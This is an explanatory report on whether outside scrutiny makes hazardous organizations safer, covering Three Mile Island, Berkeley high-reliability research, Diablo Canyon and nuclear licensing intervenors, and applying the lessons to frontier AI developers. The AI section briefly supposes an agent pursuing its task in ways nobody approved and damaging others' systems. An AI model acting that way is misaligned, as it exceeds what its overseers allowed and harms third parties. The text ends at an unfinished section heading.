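# Public scrutiny and the reliability of hazardous organizations, from nuclear plants to AI developers

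## What is a high-reliability organization, and who watches it from outside?

A high-reliability organization runs a hazardous technology at high capacity with almost no serious failures, and society expects it to have none. Air traffic control is a standard example. The idea comes from research at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1980s. Most writing on the subject covers internal practices, such as how these organizations train people, share information and check each other's work. A smaller part covers outsiders who follow their safety, such as neighbours, journalists, legislators and groups that contest licences, and the possibility that managers stay careful partly because these people are watching. That possibility now matters for the companies building the most capable AI systems, whose failures could also hurt people who had no part in the work.

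### Normal accidents

The Berkeley research began as a reply to a pessimistic theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow published in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* and later summarized in *Accidents, Normal*. The theory rests on two properties of technical systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. For example, if a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, trouble in the first stage can surface in the second. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow quickly in a fixed order with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone else can take the class if a teacher is absent. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly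 coupled.

Perrow argued that in a system of that kind, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw, get past the safeguards and cascade. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. Trying harder does not remove the risk, so Perrow wanted society to abandon some technologies, shrink others, and redesign the rest to be simpler and looser.

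Perrow developed the theory from the accident at Three Mile Island, and much later work on hazardous organizations also responds to that accident. At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor near Middletown, Pennsylvania, stopped. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, the reactor shut down automatically, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened. The valve stuck open when it should have closed, but instruments in the control room showed it as closed. No gauge measured the water covering the reactor core, so the operators relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressurizer, which looked high enough. To keep that tank from filling completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water while coolant was escaping through the valve. The core overheated,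 and over half of it melted. Little radiation got out. The roughly two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray. A presidential commission investigated, and the NRC tightened its oversight of the whole industry.

Perrow (1981), in *Normal accident at three Mile Island*, described a similar sequence of events eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve also failed and the operators also cut back the cooling water. That reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity, and the operators found the fault before it damaged the core. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with the same equipment. The memo circulated within the company, which sent it out only after Three Mile Island. An engineer at another utility had described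 the same danger in a report that the NRC received in November 1977 and did not pass on. Perrow refused to call this a breakdown in communication, because the NRC was receiving some 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year and these two warnings stood out only in hindsight. An outsider with access to the files may well not have picked them out either.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) took a different view of the cause. It concluded that the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the event would have been a minor incident. The disagreement matters because if the worst accidents result from the technology itself, scrutinizing the people who run it can improve safety only so much. But Perrow thought such system accidents were rare, and he attributed the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger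 to large, avoidable mistakes. In his account, avoidable accidents keep happening because managers face pressure to produce, investigators have an interest in blaming operators, and the public bears much of the harm. Outsiders could plausibly affect all three of these conditions.

### The organizations that did not fail

Perrow's theory implied that a number of organizations should have had disasters, but they had not. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) granted that the theory was well grounded in experience but pointed to three exceptions they were studying: the federal air traffic control system, flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, and the electricity grid of Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility. The group later added the utility's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon (Bourrier, 2011, *The legacy of the theory of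 high reliability organizations*).

The carriers were the most surprising case. Air traffic control and the utility depended on long training and stable teams, but a carrier houses about 6,000 people, many of them young and inexperienced. Rochlin and colleagues found that half the officers left each year and that the ship had to rebuild its working routines from scratch about every eighteen months. It still launched and recovered aircraft with very few accidents. Whatever made the carriers reliable took decades to build. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, though these are raw counts for all naval aircraft and do not adjust for how much the Navy flew.

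Part of the Berkeley explanation addresses a dilemma that Perrow thought might be impossible to solve. Tight coupling requires central command because there is no time to consult, but complexity requires decentralized decisions because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. On the carriers and at the other sites, the researchers saw that decisions followed the hierarchy in routine work. When the tempo rose or something went wrong, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts lists this habit along with constant training, crew members observing each other's work, and many separate channels for urgent information (twenty kinds of communication device on a nuclear-powered carrier).

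Most businesses learn by trial and error. A shop that stocks the wrong goods loses money and orders something else. Hazardous organizations are reluctant to learn this way for fear that the first error will be the last trial, an observation Roberts credits to Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini's 1991 paper *Working in Practice but Not in Theory*. The damage may be irreversible, and one failure could end the whole industry along with the plant. So these organizations have to learn instead from simulations, other people's accidents, and near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Davis-Besse was such a lesson, but it never reached the operators who needed it.

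When accidents are this rare, a clean record reveals little, since a plant that has gone ten years without one may have been careful or lucky. People inside tend to assume they were careful. The President's Commission found that before 1979, years of operation without evidence of harm to the public had turned a belief that nuclear plants were safe enough into a conviction. According to Bourrier, the Berkeley group was impressed that the organizations it chose to study kept doubting whether their own precautions were sufficient. This raises the question of whether outsiders can supply some of that doubt when insiders have too little.

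Roberts concedes that most studies of high-reliability organizations still choose their subjects because they already look reliable. An organization that failed might have had the same training, redundancy and shifting lines of authority, and a study of only reliable organizations would not reveal this. Similarly, finding that outsiders watch a reliable organization does not establish that their attention made it reliable. Air traffic control is also a weaker counterexample than it first appears because, as Perrow pointed out, separation rules and narrow flight lanes had loosened its coupling. Perrow also reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan, who in 1993 compared both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, found the Berkeley account less convincing. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*,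 consider its conclusions of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The Berkeley studies are best read as evidence that near-perfect operation is possible, and they are much weaker evidence about what causes it.

### Who is looking

Outsiders are part of the definition of a high-reliability organization. Rochlin set out six criteria in 1993, which Roberts reproduces. Four describe the work itself. The organization must deliver a high level of service, cannot easily trade safety for output, avoids trial and error in its main task, and manages events as they happen. The other two involve outsiders, who let the organization keep operating only if it stays reliable, and who notice and criticize any lapse in safety or service almost immediately.

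The regulator does some of it. An outside watcher, as the term is used here, is any party beyond both the organization and its regulator that follows its safety. In nuclear power, official review left plenty for such people to do. In 1979 the President's Commission found only one body independent of the NRC's staff that regularly reviewed safety questions, a committee of part-time members who generally met once a month. Outside watchers differ mainly in what they can make an organization do:

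- **Intervenors can contest.** An intervenor is a person or group that takes part in a licensing case as a formal party, with the right to bring evidence and oppose the application. To get in, they need standing, the legal right to be heard, which usually means showing that the outcome could harm them. When the owner of the damaged Three Mile Island reactor asked to change its licence, the NRC published a notice in 1991 offering the opportunity for a hearing.
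- **Neighbours can sometimes withhold consent.** A town or county may be able to refuse a permit, land or help with an emergency plan. Often residents get only a voice. From 1980 to 1993 a panel of citizens, scientists and state and local officials advised on the clean-up at Three Mile Island.
- **Journalists can publish.** They cannot force anyone to answer, so they depend on documents and on people willing to talk.
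- **Legislators can summon.** A committee of Congress can demand testimony and papers, and its members can go on to change the law or the regulator's budget.
- **Advocacy groups and independent experts mostly work through the others.** They find engineers for intervenors, documents for journalists and questions for legislators. Some experts test or review a system directly, but usually by agreement with the organization, which can end the arrangement.

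Other industries also face outside scrutiny. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, lists pressure from outside interest groups among the influences on the agency's management. Researchers know less about how much such scrutiny contributes to safety. Roberts notes that two colleagues in the field, Paul Schulman and Emery Roe, consider public dread of a hazard and regulation to be critical but understudied influences on reliability.

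### From reactors to AI models

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. The developer first trains a model on large amounts of text and other data to predict what comes next. It then trains the model further by rewarding the answers and actions it wants, such as working code. Nobody programs the resulting behaviour line by line, so the company has to test the model to find out what it can do and where it goes wrong. Staff often use a model before the public does, to write software or to help with research on the next model. This is called internal deployment, and it can continue for months, whether or not the company releases the model. To release a model, the company offers it to customers through an app or a paid connection to its servers, or publishes its parameters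 (the numbers set by training) for anyone to download. It usually also publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

Most of the people who could be harmed by a failure at an AI developer work outside the company. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. Many models now act as agents, carrying out long tasks with access to a computer and perhaps the internet. An agent can damage other people's systems by mistake or by pursuing its task in a way nobody approved. This can happen during testing or internal deployment, before any outsider knows the model exists. A thief who copies the model's parameters can run it without the company's safeguards. Because millions of people may use the same model, one defect can appear in many places at once.

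AI developers differ from nuclear plant operators in at least two ways. A reactor's operator tries to keep the hazard inside the building, while an AI developer sells access to its product as widely as it can. Developers also routinely learn by trial and error, releasing a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. By Rochlin's criteria, this counts against calling them high-reliability organizations, at least for now. The label was never meant for every risky enterprise, and according to Bourrier, the Berkeley group did not apply it to NASA. Still, the underlying problem is similar to that of nuclear power, in that a private organization runs something that could badly hurt strangers and knows far more about the danger than they do.

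This leaves two questions. Does outside scrutiny make hazardous organizations safer, and if so, which kinds of watcher and which powers are responsible? And do the people now following frontier AI developers have those powers, or only appear to?

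## Why would being watched make an organization more reliable?

Constant training, spare staff and rewards for reporting mistakes cost money and often require managers to change how they behave. Todd La Porte, the political scientist who founded the Berkeley project, doubted that an organization could sustain these practices over the long term on internal resolve alone. After many years without an accident, the spending has produced no visible result, and somebody will eventually propose cutting it. In his account, relationships with outsiders help the organization resist such cuts.

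### La Porte's external conditions

In 1996 La Porte published a list of traits that the Berkeley group had observed in high-reliability organizations. La Porte (1998), in *Institutional Strain and Precarious Values in Meeting Future Nuclear Challenges*, reprinted the list and applied it to a plutonium facility. Nine of the traits are internal, such as technical competence and flexible decision-making. The other four are external:

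- Senior people in the parent organization can see how the unit is performing.
- Groups with a stake in the unit's work have a strong presence.
- The unit has regular ways of dealing with these watchers, which La Porte calls "boundary spanning".
- The watchers can get credible, current information about operations in time to use it.

A parent organization owns or runs the unit, so it does not count as an outside watcher here. The other three conditions do concern outsiders, and they depend on each other, because a citizens' group needs information to do more than guess, and that information has no effect unless someone reads it.

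Popular accounts have largely dropped this half of the list. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, a summary for practitioners of the 1991 paper by La Porte and Paula Consolini, gives the four conditions that later writers drew from the Berkeley work: leadership that puts safety first, redundancy, a decentralized culture of reliability, and continuous training. All four are internal, so a company could adopt them without telling anyone outside what it was doing.

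La Porte gave outsiders a larger role when a hazard lasts for generations, as plutonium and radioactive waste do. He and Ann Keller introduced the idea of institutional constancy, which means staying faithful to a mission, and to the operating practices it requires, while politics and society change. Their conditions for constancy include vigorous reinforcement from regulators and public "watching" groups. The watching groups need a recognized role and some money to do this well. La Porte and Daniel Metlay's companion list of ways an agency can earn public trust includes early and continuous involvement of advisory groups, candid and rapid answers to their questions, and resources for host communities to detect and respond to unexpected costs.

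The argument for outside involvement is unusually strong for waste storage because the normal feedback is missing. If a waste store leaks in a hundred years, nobody will be able to punish the managers who built it. People today can only judge how competently those managers are working now, and only if the managers let them observe their work.

### The plutonium division at Los Alamos

La Porte tried the list out at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where the division that handles plutonium had invited him to observe it. He worked there on and off for about a year and interviewed over 110 people, from technicians who handle plutonium in sealed glove boxes to university and government officials. The division was about to start rebuilding up to 50 plutonium cores for nuclear weapons each year, alongside its research.

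La Porte rated how evident each trait was in the division. Seven of the nine internal traits were at least somewhat evident, and the sense of mission was especially clear. The other two, processes for seeking improvement and rewards for people who report errors, including their own, were only beginning to appear. Staff expected punishment if they admitted a mistake, and this expectation was reinforced by stories about how senior managers, the University of California (which ran the laboratory) and the Department of Energy (which paid for it) had reacted to past problems.

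Only one of the four external conditions was clearly present. The university and the department were both paying close attention, though La Porte found that their attention had so far been mostly punitive. Some outside groups opposed the laboratory's programmes, and the state of New Mexico followed its environmental effects, but they looked at the laboratory as a whole. Almost nobody in the region followed weapons production in particular. Because there were no outside groups doing so, the division had no means of dealing with them. Evidently a famous and controversial institution can attract plenty of attention while its most hazardous work gets very little.

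La Porte considered this a lost opportunity. He thought that in the right circumstances, outside groups could support the division's case for enough money to run reliably and help its leaders resist pressure to cut corners. He expected the gap to persist unless the laboratory made a deliberate effort to close it.

The assessment is weaker evidence than its ratings suggest. La Porte called the ratings hypotheses and warned readers against treating them as grades. He had to imagine himself as an outsider to judge how open the division looked, and he did not check whether real outsiders agreed. The results also raise doubts about his theory, because the division had acquired most of the internal traits while almost no outside group was watching its production work. But La Porte's claim was about sustaining those traits over a long period, which a single year of observation could not test.

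### The "gold fish bowl" at Diablo Canyon

The Berkeley group studied scrutiny more closely at Diablo Canyon, Pacific Gas and Electric's nuclear plant on the California coast. *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement* (La Porte and Thomas, 1993) describes the fieldwork, which began in early autumn 1989. Over six months, a team of social scientists spent more than 100 person-days at the plant, at all hours. They interviewed over 100 people, sat in on management meetings and watched control room shifts change. They sent a questionnaire to about 550 of the 1,100 employees, and roughly 80 percent replied.

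The team had not planned to study regulation, but Diablo Canyon's behaviour towards the NRC surprised them. Earlier research had led them to expect a company that tried to win over its regulator, resisted it, or did the minimum. Instead, the plant set itself stricter standards than the NRC required. About 125 people on site, over a tenth of the workforce, worked in inspection, safety and quality control. Their positions cost about $12.5 million, at the researchers' estimate of $100,000 each. About 130 review groups met each year to investigate failures.

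One of the researchers asked a senior manager in radiation protection what it was like to live in a regulatory "gold fish bowl". The manager replied that NRC inspectors always seemed to arrive expecting a cover-up, so he would give them a list of the plant's four or five most serious problems and invite them to check whether his solutions were working. "We try to be better than they are at finding and fixing problems," he said.

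The NRC gave the plant good reasons to be this candid. It kept two inspectors at a site where up to 2,000 people might be working, so it depended on the plant to report its own faults. It could be much harsher about faults that it found first. In one case, a small mistake in an appendix to an engineering drawing came to light seven years after the plant had filed it. The NRC fined the plant heavily and made it check all its drawings. Inspectors could also delay a restart, and each reactor earned $2.4 million a day. Managers thought hard before refusing a change that an inspector merely hoped for, even if they considered it unnecessary.

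Still, the scrutiny La Porte and Thomas describe comes mainly from the regulator. They mention the press, local governments and citizens' groups in a footnote, and they pass quickly over the decade of controversy before the plant opened. Their study is good evidence of how people behave when they expect competent inspectors with real powers, but it leaves open whether a newspaper or a residents' group would have the same effect.

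### How scrutiny could change conduct

Outsiders might improve safety in several ways, each of which requires different things of them. The simplest is detection, in which an outsider finds a fault that insiders have missed and the organization fixes it. But two inspectors among 2,000 workers will miss most faults, and a citizens' group that cannot enter the site will usually miss more.

Public scrutiny can deter carelessness even if outsiders miss most faults, as long as they find enough to make carelessness unprofitable. Suppose, using invented figures, that a shortcut saves a company $2 million but leads to $20 million in fines and lost business if anyone finds out. The shortcut is profitable on average only if the chance of detection is below 10 percent. But suppose the company can also spend $0.5 million on concealment, for example by keeping awkward findings out of written reports,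 and that this cuts the chance of detection to 2 percent. The expected penalty is then $0.4 million, so the shortcut is profitable on average even after paying for the concealment.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Cost of concealment | Average result of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak scrutiny | 5% | $1m | none | gain of $1m |
| Stronger scrutiny | 15% | $3m | none | loss of $1m |
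| Stronger scrutiny, with concealment | 2% | $0.4m | $0.5m | gain of $1.1m |

The stronger scrutiny has made matters worse, because the company still takes the shortcut and outsiders are now less likely to learn about it. A larger penalty would help only if it exceeded $75 million, and it would also make concealment more valuable. Scott Sagan, who studied accidents with nuclear weapons, also worried that blame encourages secrecy.

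The NRC's approach at Diablo Canyon dealt with part of this problem. It treated faults more leniently when the plant reported them, so the plant was better off reporting them than hiding them. It also kept inspectors on site with open access to operating data, which made faults difficult to hide. Most outside watchers can't offer that leniency or get that access. A journalist who learns of a fault from the company itself will probably still publish it, and readers may not give the company much credit for its candour.

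Managers do not make this calculation every day. La Porte and Thomas thought that the threat of punishment at Diablo Canyon had become more a background possibility than a daily motive. The manager with the list of problems expected questions, so he looked for the answers before anyone asked. When people expect to explain a decision to a sceptical stranger, they work out their reasons and sometimes discover that the reasons are poor, which can happen even if the stranger never comes.

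La Porte and Thomas found support for this in a 1982 study of several regulatory agencies by Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan. Bardach and Kagan concluded that the main benefits of tough enforcement may be indirect. Firms do more because of the general threat of enforcement than because of any particular order from an inspector. Larger firms respond to the threat by hiring specialists to keep them out of trouble, and these specialists gradually gain authority over other managers.

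But a company can also prepare for questions by polishing its answers instead of improving its equipment. It is probably less likely to do this when the questioner can tell the difference. Staff at Diablo Canyon had more respect for NRC inspectors with strong technical skills.

Finally, outsiders can provide political support for spending on safety. La Porte hoped for this at Los Alamos, and Bardach and Kagan saw something similar inside firms, where compliance managers sometimes cited the threat of tougher enforcement when they asked for expensive pollution controls. An outside group can have this effect even if it finds no faults or is hostile to the company. Diablo Canyon is a poor place to look for this effect because, until shortly before the study, engineers there could usually get money for anything with a good technical rationale.

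Pressure does not always make an organization more careful. La Porte and Thomas suggest that a firm under strong pressure will resist if it considers the rules too severe, but will go beyond them if it believes it understands safety better than the regulator and has the expertise to act on that belief. On this view, scrutiny works best on organizations that already have people who want to do the job well.

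### Police patrols and fire alarms

Most outside watchers cannot fine a company or shut down a reactor, but they can complain to somebody who can. This arrangement is usually called fire-alarm oversight, a name from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984). The paper is about Congress, which seemed to put little effort into checking federal agencies. It contrasts fire alarms with "police patrols", in which legislators go through an agency's work themselves, looking for trouble. With a fire alarm, legislators set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and they step in when somebody does.

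Fire alarms are less work for legislators than police patrols, and they may prevent some misconduct even when nobody uses them. Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, explains that an agency is less likely to stray if it knows that affected groups can report it to Congress. Congress can also choose who gets an alarm, by making it easier for particular groups to take part in an agency's decisions. The right to contest a nuclear licence is an alarm of this kind. The idea is still current. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide for members of Congress and their staff, has a section on police patrols and fire alarms. The manual describes its lessons as generally applicable to oversight of private companies too.

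Complaints can alert legislators to an agency's problems only if someone is watching the agency. Seifter (2018) found that state agencies in the United States are generally less transparent than federal ones. Watchdog groups and a shrinking state-level press also follow them less closely. A right to complain does little for people who do not know what the agency is doing. Bawn points out that the people who do complain have their own interests, since the agency's decisions affect them. Legislators therefore have to work out which complaints to believe.

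Public oversight is also harder when disasters are rare. Residents near a smelly factory will notice and complain, but those near a reactor with a faulty relief valve will notice nothing until the accident. If the harm is sudden and catastrophic, people can raise the alarm early only if they hear about near misses, failed tests or worried staff. Fire-alarm oversight of such hazards therefore depends heavily on La Porte's condition about timely operational information.

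Political scientists disagree about how well oversight works, even for ordinary agencies. According to *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, decades of research have not resolved whether legislatures succeed in controlling what agencies do.

### Reliable organizations, chosen for being reliable

The Berkeley studies covered only successful organizations, so they cannot show that outside watchers made any of them more reliable. To test the theory, researchers would need to compare organizations that had many watchers with organizations that had few, including some that failed.

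The definition of a high reliability organization makes this problem harder to fix. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, stresses that the original concept rested on society's demand for failure-free operation. Every organization that fits the definition is therefore under outside pressure, so finding that pressure is no discovery. Perrow also argued that the field researchers had become too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively.

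A comparison within Pacific Gas and Electric comes nearer to a test. The Berkeley team also studied one of the company's fossil-fuel power stations, which had a far less extensive set of units for checking quality than the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Diablo Canyon was under much closer watch, but it was also much more dangerous, so people there might have taken more care because of the radiation even if nobody had been watching. Hazard attracts scrutiny and also gives staff a reason to be careful, so scrutiny and care will tend to occur together whether or not one causes the other.

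Reliability could also make a plant more open, since a plant with few serious problems risks little by giving inspectors a list of them. Other evidence suggests that close regulation alone does not make a plant careful. La Porte and Thomas cite Feinstein's 1989 analysis of more than 1,000 NRC inspections at 17 plants. Although all the plants had the same federal regulator, the analysis found that management style and the particular technology seemed to be important in explaining which ones broke the rules.

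The aircraft carriers are a problem for any strong version of the theory. A ship at sea has no neighbours, and journalists and citizens' groups cannot drop in, yet the carriers ran flight operations with very few accidents. The Navy itself was watching, so perhaps oversight by an attentive parent body can produce much of the effect. That would fit La Porte's list, but it would give outside groups a smaller role than he did.

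The theory could still be right. Its mechanisms are plausible, and the Diablo Canyon fieldwork shows managers acting on some of them. But to show that outside watchers make organizations more reliable, researchers would need evidence from places where scrutiny varied for reasons other than how dangerous the work was or how well it was managed.

### Would it work for a technology that nobody fully understands?

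Air traffic controllers and reactor operators do much the same work every day, with technology that engineers largely understand. The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant had over 4,500 written procedures, and one senior engineer thought it was about 80 percent of the way to having a procedure for everything. An inspector there could compare a drawing with the actual pipe, but a frontier AI developer has no comparable drawing of its model, and its next model may behave differently from the last.

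If neither staff nor outsiders can tell whether a precaution works, this could undermine scrutiny as well as internal management, because outsiders may reward precautions that look impressive. Staff might borrow aviation checklists that do not fit their work, complete them mechanically, and get used to ignoring the results. The doubts that Dulac and colleagues raised about the Berkeley findings seem stronger when no one can tell whether precautions work.

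La Porte applied his list to a research laboratory, Los Alamos, but this only slightly strengthens the case for applying it to AI developers. Los Alamos had an open, university-like culture that many AI researchers would recognize, and its scientists worried that production work would damage that culture. La Porte was there because the laboratory was taking on the production of weapon parts, and he aimed his list at that work. It was more routine and better understood than the laboratory's research, and it was the part of Los Alamos least like an AI developer.

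Many of the things that could go wrong at an AI developer are fairly ordinary. Someone might steal the model's parameters, an agent might have internet access during a test when it should not, or the company might skip a test it had promised to run. An outsider can ask about any of these without understanding how a neural network produces its answers, and the company should be able to say what it did.

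La Porte's reasoning about long-lived hazards may be useful for the less ordinary dangers. When nobody can yet judge a decision by its results, outsiders can still examine how the organization reached it, including who reviewed the evidence, who disagreed, and what would have changed the decision. Even a careful process can produce a wrong answer, especially if everyone involved shares a mistaken assumption. But written procedures did not make the staff at Diablo Canyon complacent. They assumed that every procedure had a potential flaw, and one told the researchers that they got nervous when something seemed right. Organizations that understand their technology less well have even more reason to think this way, and outsiders who do not share their assumptions can help.

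These mechanisms probably do not all carry over equally well to AI developers. Deterrence requires some agreement about what counts as a violation. The NRC limited radiation exposure to 5 rem per worker per year, but there is no comparably settled limit on how dangerous an AI model may be. Expecting to be questioned can make developers more careful even without such a limit, if the people asking the questions know enough to recognize an evasive answer. Political support for safety spending may carry over most easily, since it requires only that executives care what outsiders think, but it does not ensure that the money goes to precautions that work.

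## What have intervenors in nuclear licensing contributed to safety?

American nuclear licensing gives outsiders unusual power over a hazardous organization. Someone who lives near a planned reactor can bring experts before a panel of judges and argue that the NRC should refuse the licence. If outside scrutiny makes dangerous technology safer, the effect should be visible here. The evidence suggests that intervenors seldom won a safety change at the plant they were contesting. They had more influence on the rules for all plants, and probably on how carefully the NRC's staff worked.

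### How an outsider contests a reactor

For decades a company needed a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it, but newer plants can get a combined licence. Under section 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act, people a licensing decision could affect may ask for a hearing. In 1962 Congress authorized special boards to hold these hearings for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor. Murphy, a law professor who sat on the boards, explains in the 1968 article *Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards* why the hearings are needed. The company and the regulator's staff do most of the safety work, and somebody has to test their judgement in public unless people are to trust them completely.

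NRC's *ASLBP Responsibilities* and Hansell, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proceedings*, a 1982 guide for intervenors, describe the main steps:

1. **Notice.** The NRC announces the application, and outsiders have a limited time to ask for a hearing.
2. **Standing.** They show that the outcome could affect their property, income or some other interest.
3. **Contentions.** They set out specific objections to this application. The board decides which ones it will hear.
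4. **Documents.** The parties disclose relevant documents to each other.
5. **Hearing.** Witnesses submit written testimony and then answer the judges' questions under oath. Opposing lawyers can cross-examine them only in some circumstances.
6. **Decision.** The board rules in writing. The loser can appeal to the NRC's commissioners and then to the federal courts.

A licensing board normally has one lawyer and two technical experts, so intervenors do not have to explain the basics of reactors. Getting a contention admitted is harder, because intervenors usually cannot challenge the NRC's own regulations in a licensing case. In the 1970s, for example, one regulation capped anyone's radiation dose from a plant at 0.5 rem a year, and another required releases to be as low as reasonably achievable. An intervenor could not argue that the cap was too high, but could argue that a particular plant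 was able to reduce its releases further.

The NRC's staff are also a party to the hearing. They review the application first, and by the time of the hearing they usually support it. Murphy noted that no company had yet pursued an application over the staff's objection, so all the opposition in contested hearings came from the public.

### How often intervenors won

Cohen, in *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, a 1979 study, counted what happened to intervenors' objections. Cohen took a sample of 116 reactors whose owners applied for construction permits between 1966 and 1974, and recorded how the boards finally resolved each type of issue. Intervention was common. Of 92 cases that had ended before 1977, only 18 percent went uncontested, though well-funded groups took part in just a third. Leaving out complaints about procedure, the results were:

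| Subject | Issues raised | Decided against intervenors | Tests or monitoring ordered | Change granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental review | 25 | 21 | 0 | 4 |
| Environmental effects, such as warm water | 22 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Safety in normal operation | 24 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Accidents | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality assurance, evacuation and security | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

(The outcome of two environmental issues is unknown.)

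Intervenors raised 56 safety issues, and the most they obtained was an order for tests or monitoring, in four instances. Licensing boards turned away every issue about accidents, quality assurance, evacuation and security because they considered such questions generic, meaning that the answer applied to many plants and belonged in a regulation. Some boards reached this conclusion only after hearing the intervenors' evidence.

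Reactor designs changed during licensing. By 1978 the NRC had required amendments to every construction permit application it approved, so its staff were evidently finding things to correct. It is not always clear who deserves the credit. One company moved a planned reactor from Newbold Island to Hope Creek, in New Jersey, after a contested review concluded that too many people lived near the original site. At the new site, a member of the public who was not a party to the case pointed out that boats carrying liquefied natural gas often passed by.

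Cohen concluded that intervenors had a negligible effect on the design of the plants they contested. The analysis covers only construction permits from before the Three Mile Island accident, and it leaves out anything intervenors achieved by changing the regulations.

### The core cooling hearings

If a large pipe breaks in a reactor, the water that cools the core escapes, and an emergency system has to replace it before the fuel melts. In small AEC-sponsored experiments in Idaho around 1970, much of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the simulated core. Intervenors raised the problem in one licensing case after another. The AEC eventually dealt with it for all plants together in long hearings in 1972 and 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied much of the technical criticism at those hearings.

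The critics showed that the AEC had weak evidence that the emergency systems would work, though they could not prove that the systems would fail, since nobody had tested one at full scale. Specialists from the AEC's own laboratories testified to similar doubts. The AEC then adopted stricter criteria. Among other things, it lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal casing in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

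According to Cohen, the regulator had forced only two major changes on existing plants by 1978, one to core cooling and the other to fire protection. The fire protection changes followed a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama and cost about $1 million per plant. The core cooling changes cost far more, and Consolidated Edison shut down its Indian Point 1 reactor, which had been running for some years, rather than pay for a new system.

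This is the strongest case for the value of intervenors, although they share the credit with critics inside the AEC, who had run the experiments and understood them best. The intervenors kept raising the issue until the AEC held a public proceeding where those specialists had to answer questions. The AEC might well not have held one otherwise. But the hearings concentrated on large pipe breaks, whereas the coolant at Three Mile Island escaped through a stuck valve.

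### Diablo Canyon: who found what?

The Berkeley researchers who admired Diablo Canyon's handling of inspectors arrived after about a decade of disputes over whether the plant should open. Much of the crucial information came from people other than intervenors. Oil-company geologists found the Hosgri earthquake fault a few miles offshore after Pacific Gas and Electric had started building. Local intervenors argued that the plant could not withstand a major earthquake on the fault, and the utility strengthened the plant.

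In September 1981, days after the NRC had licensed the first reactor for low-power testing, the company's own engineers found that they had used the wrong drawing to calculate earthquake loads on some equipment. Years of hearings on earthquakes had not exposed the mistake. The NRC suspended the licence that November and required an independent check of the design.

Intervenors contributed more on quality assurance, a builder's system for checking materials, welds and other work. *Declaration of Richard B. Hubbard on Breakdowns in Construction Quality Assurance* (Hubbard, 1983) presented evidence for the governor of California, who was taking part in the case. It relied on sworn statements from Virgil Tennyson, the quality manager at H. P. Foley, a major contractor, and from Tennyson's assistant, Richard Roam. Asked whether his department was truly independent, Tennyson answered, "Not in any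 way." Roam said a Pacific Gas and Electric engineer came by at 7:30 every morning to ask why he was still hanging red tags on work.

Their other evidence was more specific. Foley had between 200 and 300 electricians working at the plant before it set up detailed quality procedures in about August 1974. It had no written qualifications for inspectors until about 1982, and Tennyson sometimes had to train new inspectors whose applications he had never seen. He said that Pacific Gas and Electric had repeatedly told Foley that it did not have to follow the national standard for inspectors. But a witness for the utility had implied to the licensing board in 1977 that such standards applied.

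An NRC inspector making occasional visits could easily miss most of this. But Tennyson and Roam already knew it, and the governor's team mainly gave them a way to report it and an expert who could match each complaint to an NRC requirement. Hubbard inferred that further major errors were extremely likely. That is reasonable if the checks were as poor as the two men described, but poor checks do not prove that any particular weld was bad. The NRC gave the first reactor its full-power licence in 1984.

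Five years later, the Berkeley team met managers at the plant who volunteered their worst problems to inspectors. The company may have learned this openness from the licensing dispute, but the suspension or the change from building a plant to running one could also explain it.

### Vogtle

The groups that contested two new reactors at the Vogtle site in Georgia had fewer resources than Diablo Canyon's intervenors, who could call on insiders. Five non-profit organizations asked to intervene in November 2008 and filed three contentions, each alleging that the application's safety report omitted critical information. The board dismissed two and, in May 2010, resolved the third without a full evidentiary hearing.

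The commissioners approved the licence in February 2012 by four votes to one, ending a 34-year gap in the licensing of new reactors. The NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because he wanted a binding commitment that the plant would apply the lessons of the 2011 Fukushima accident before it operated. So the objection that came closest to changing the licence was from inside the agency.

### Do hearings make the staff more careful?

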